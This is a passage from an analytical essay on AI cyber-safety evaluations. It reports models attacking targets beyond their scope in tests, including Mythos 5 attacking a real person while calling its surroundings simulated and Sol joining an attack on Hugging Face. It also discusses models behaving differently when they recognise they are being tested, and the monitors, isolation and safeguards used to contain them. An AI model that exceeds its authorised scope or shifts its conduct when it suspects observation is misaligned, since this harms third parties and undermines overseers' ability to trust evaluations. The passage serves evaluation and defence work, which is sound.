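Opus 5.5's zero is more reassuring than GPT-5.5's. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or out of scope, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. A more capable model that reasoned like GPT-5.5 might go ahead with the attack. GPT-5.5's successor, Sol, did so in 7% of runs, although Sol gave different reasons for stopping.

The newer Claude models attacked far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and according to XenoSpectrum, the company suggests that better alignment training may have contributed to the improvement. But Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently credit training for it, because the newer models were also much better at recognising when their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility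 of such a test in only 2% of runs.

A model's belief that it is being tested can distort these results in either direction. Astra may have attacked more often because it thought its surroundings were fake, and the newer Claude models may have behaved better because they recognised a test.

By a rough calculation, test awareness alone could explain the whole improvement only if the models recognised the test in almost every run. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, but otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5. For its rate to fall from 60% to 0.3%, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5% of runs. Opus 5, at 1%, would have to do so in about 98%. Models could be that consistent across 100 scenarios of the same type, particularly since they do not always write down what they suspect. But if they recognised the test noticeably less often, something else must have helped,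 most likely training.

Other figures suggest that awareness of being tested is common but not universal, although they come from different tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites Anthropic's finding that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. According to cheema, awareness shaped a substantive choice in 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers cannot correct for it.

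To correct for models recognizing that they are being tested, OpenAI removed the cases in which either model mentioned a test from its simulation of internal coding work. Astra still received about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% in the full set, so stated awareness of testing doesn't explain Astra's advantage in that simulation. However, the correction can't account for cases in which a model suspected a test without saying so, and behavior on coding tasks is a poor guide to behavior in hacking exercises.

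Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and sabotage before the model's release. Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest reasoning setting. Because of this and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. AISI recommends that evaluators take harmful conduct seriously even when a model says its surroundings are simulated, because Mythos 5 said this while attacking a real person.

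### Four settings for the same ability

If safety depends on how a model is deployed, the same model can be acceptable in one deployment and dangerous in another. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack on Hugging Face when OpenAI ran it without public safeguards. OpenAI says later tests indicate that its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident.

| Setting | Main protections | Main weakness |
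|---|---|---|
| Filtered public product | Refusals, filters, monitoring and the power to close accounts | Many users can look for failures |
| Vetted access for defenders | Checks on users, with fewer technical limits | Approved users may misuse the access or lose control of it |
| Internal use with safeguards off | Containment, monitoring and staff who can stop a run | One mistake may expose outside systems |
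| Open weights | Whatever the person running the model keeps | The developer cannot withdraw the model or enforce safeguards |

A filtered public product gives the developer the most control over what ordinary users can do, but it hinders defenders. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interfere with users' work more at launch than it ultimately wanted, including work unrelated to security. It therefore planned to let a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cyber work first, then extend this access to defenders through Daybreak Blue.

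Vetted access relies less on filters and more on knowing who the user is. This reduces the risk from strangers, but it does little to stop a model from going beyond its instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to defenders by invitation, without the filters built into its public counterpart, Fable 5. AISI's findings are therefore more relevant to these defenders than to users of Fable 5. An honest customer could still face the problem AISI did, particularly if the scope is unclear and nobody is watching the run.

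For internal testing, the most important protections are outside the model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and tightened isolation and network controls. It encrypted Astra's weights and required all uses of Astra with tools to run under a monitor that can alert staff. Each version also had to pass alignment tests before wider internal use. UK AISI now requires evaluators to justify giving a model internet access. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) sets out the principle that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

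Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, considers lack of monitoring the common failure in the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI. "You just don't test without monitoring," he says in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. He is persuasive that monitoring should be a minimum requirement, but it cannot replace containment, because a model might do serious damage before anybody responds.

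The Institute for Security and Technology wants safety work to focus less on tests before release and more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. These measures would help in the first three settings, because somebody still controls the model, but would do little for open-weight models.

### Kimi K3 and the loss of control over weights

A safety argument based on refusals is weakest for open-weight models. AISI points out that users who have a model's weights can remove its safeguards and run copies on private systems that nobody else monitors. A developer that later discovers a problem cannot recall those copies.

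The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) shows how much can be said for a model's safety when the argument rests only on what the model is unable to do. In July, UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published this joint government assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, shortly before the planned release of its weights.

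| Test | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Code execution in *ExploitBench* | 0 of 41 flaws | 20 of 41, on average |
| Average progress in The Last Ones | Step 17 of 32 | Step 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in The Last Ones | 1 of 10 attempts | 6 and 7 of 10 for the two strongest |

Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. UK AISI and CAISI had switched off the external filters on the American models to measure their full ability, so the table compares the models' skill, not the products available to the public. An ordinary user might have got more help with hacking from Kimi K3 than from a stronger model with working filters.

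The results support only a limited claim of inability. If the 41 flaws were a fair sample, a score of zero would rule out, at 95% confidence, a success rate above about 7% on similar flaws under the same conditions. But UK AISI and CAISI conclude from the one completed attack that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks when someone directs it to and provides initial access. That danger would remain even if the model could not build advanced browser exploits.

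TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* confirms that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence. Anyone with the weights can now add tools to the model or train it further, so anyone arguing that it is safe because it lacks the ability to attack must allow for abilities that the July tests did not find. Someone who stole a closed model's weights could make the same changes, which is one reason to encrypt them.

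Safeguards on closed models are still useful, partly because they give defenders time before open models reach similar ability. Import AI (2026) quotes AISI's estimate that two recent open models perform about as well on narrow cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap applied to Astra, an open model of similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. The real delay could be longer, since open models trail further behind on long attacks, and the gap may also change over time. Defenders could use the delay to repair flaws that the closed models find.

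### Whether "latently dangerous" is a useful label

One objection to the sceptics is that nearly every capable model could do harm under some conditions, as could a security scanner or a skilled employee. Calling all of them unsafe doesn't help anyone decide which models to restrict, and it may encourage developers to withhold tools from the people who repair software.

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that attackers can profit from automated attacks even if most attempts fail, because each attempt costs so little. They conclude that defenders need agents that can exploit weaknesses in the defenders' own systems and show which ones attackers are likely to use. In their view, refusals and filters may slow misuse but cannot stop an attacker who controls an open model.

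This is a good argument against treating exploitation skill as purely harmful, but a weaker one against safeguards on closed models, because the best open models are less capable and many attackers lack the expertise to adapt them. Zhuo and colleagues would also restrict access. They would confine offensive agents to audited cyber ranges and use what these agents learn to train separate agents that can only defend.

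A judgment about a model's safety is more useful when it states the conditions under which the model would be dangerous. CSIS recommends that evaluators specify the harm, the attacker, the resources the attacker already has, and the obstacle the model would remove. It also recommends that they consider what people could do with existing tools and whether the same ability strengthens defence. Under this approach, an ability counts as dangerous only if it materially weakens an obstacle on a credible path to harm.

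For Kimi K3, a specific warning would be that someone with initial access to a small, poorly defended network could use the model to attack it. For Astra, it would be that someone who defeated several safeguards could get help attacking much harder targets. Astra has more ability, but an attacker would also face more barriers, and calling both models "latently dangerous" would hide that difference. Specific warnings also make it easier to choose a response. Owners of small networks can repair known flaws, while OpenAI has to keep testing its safeguards and protect Astra's weights. Neither measure requires refusing to help defenders find out whether a flaw in their own software is exploitable.
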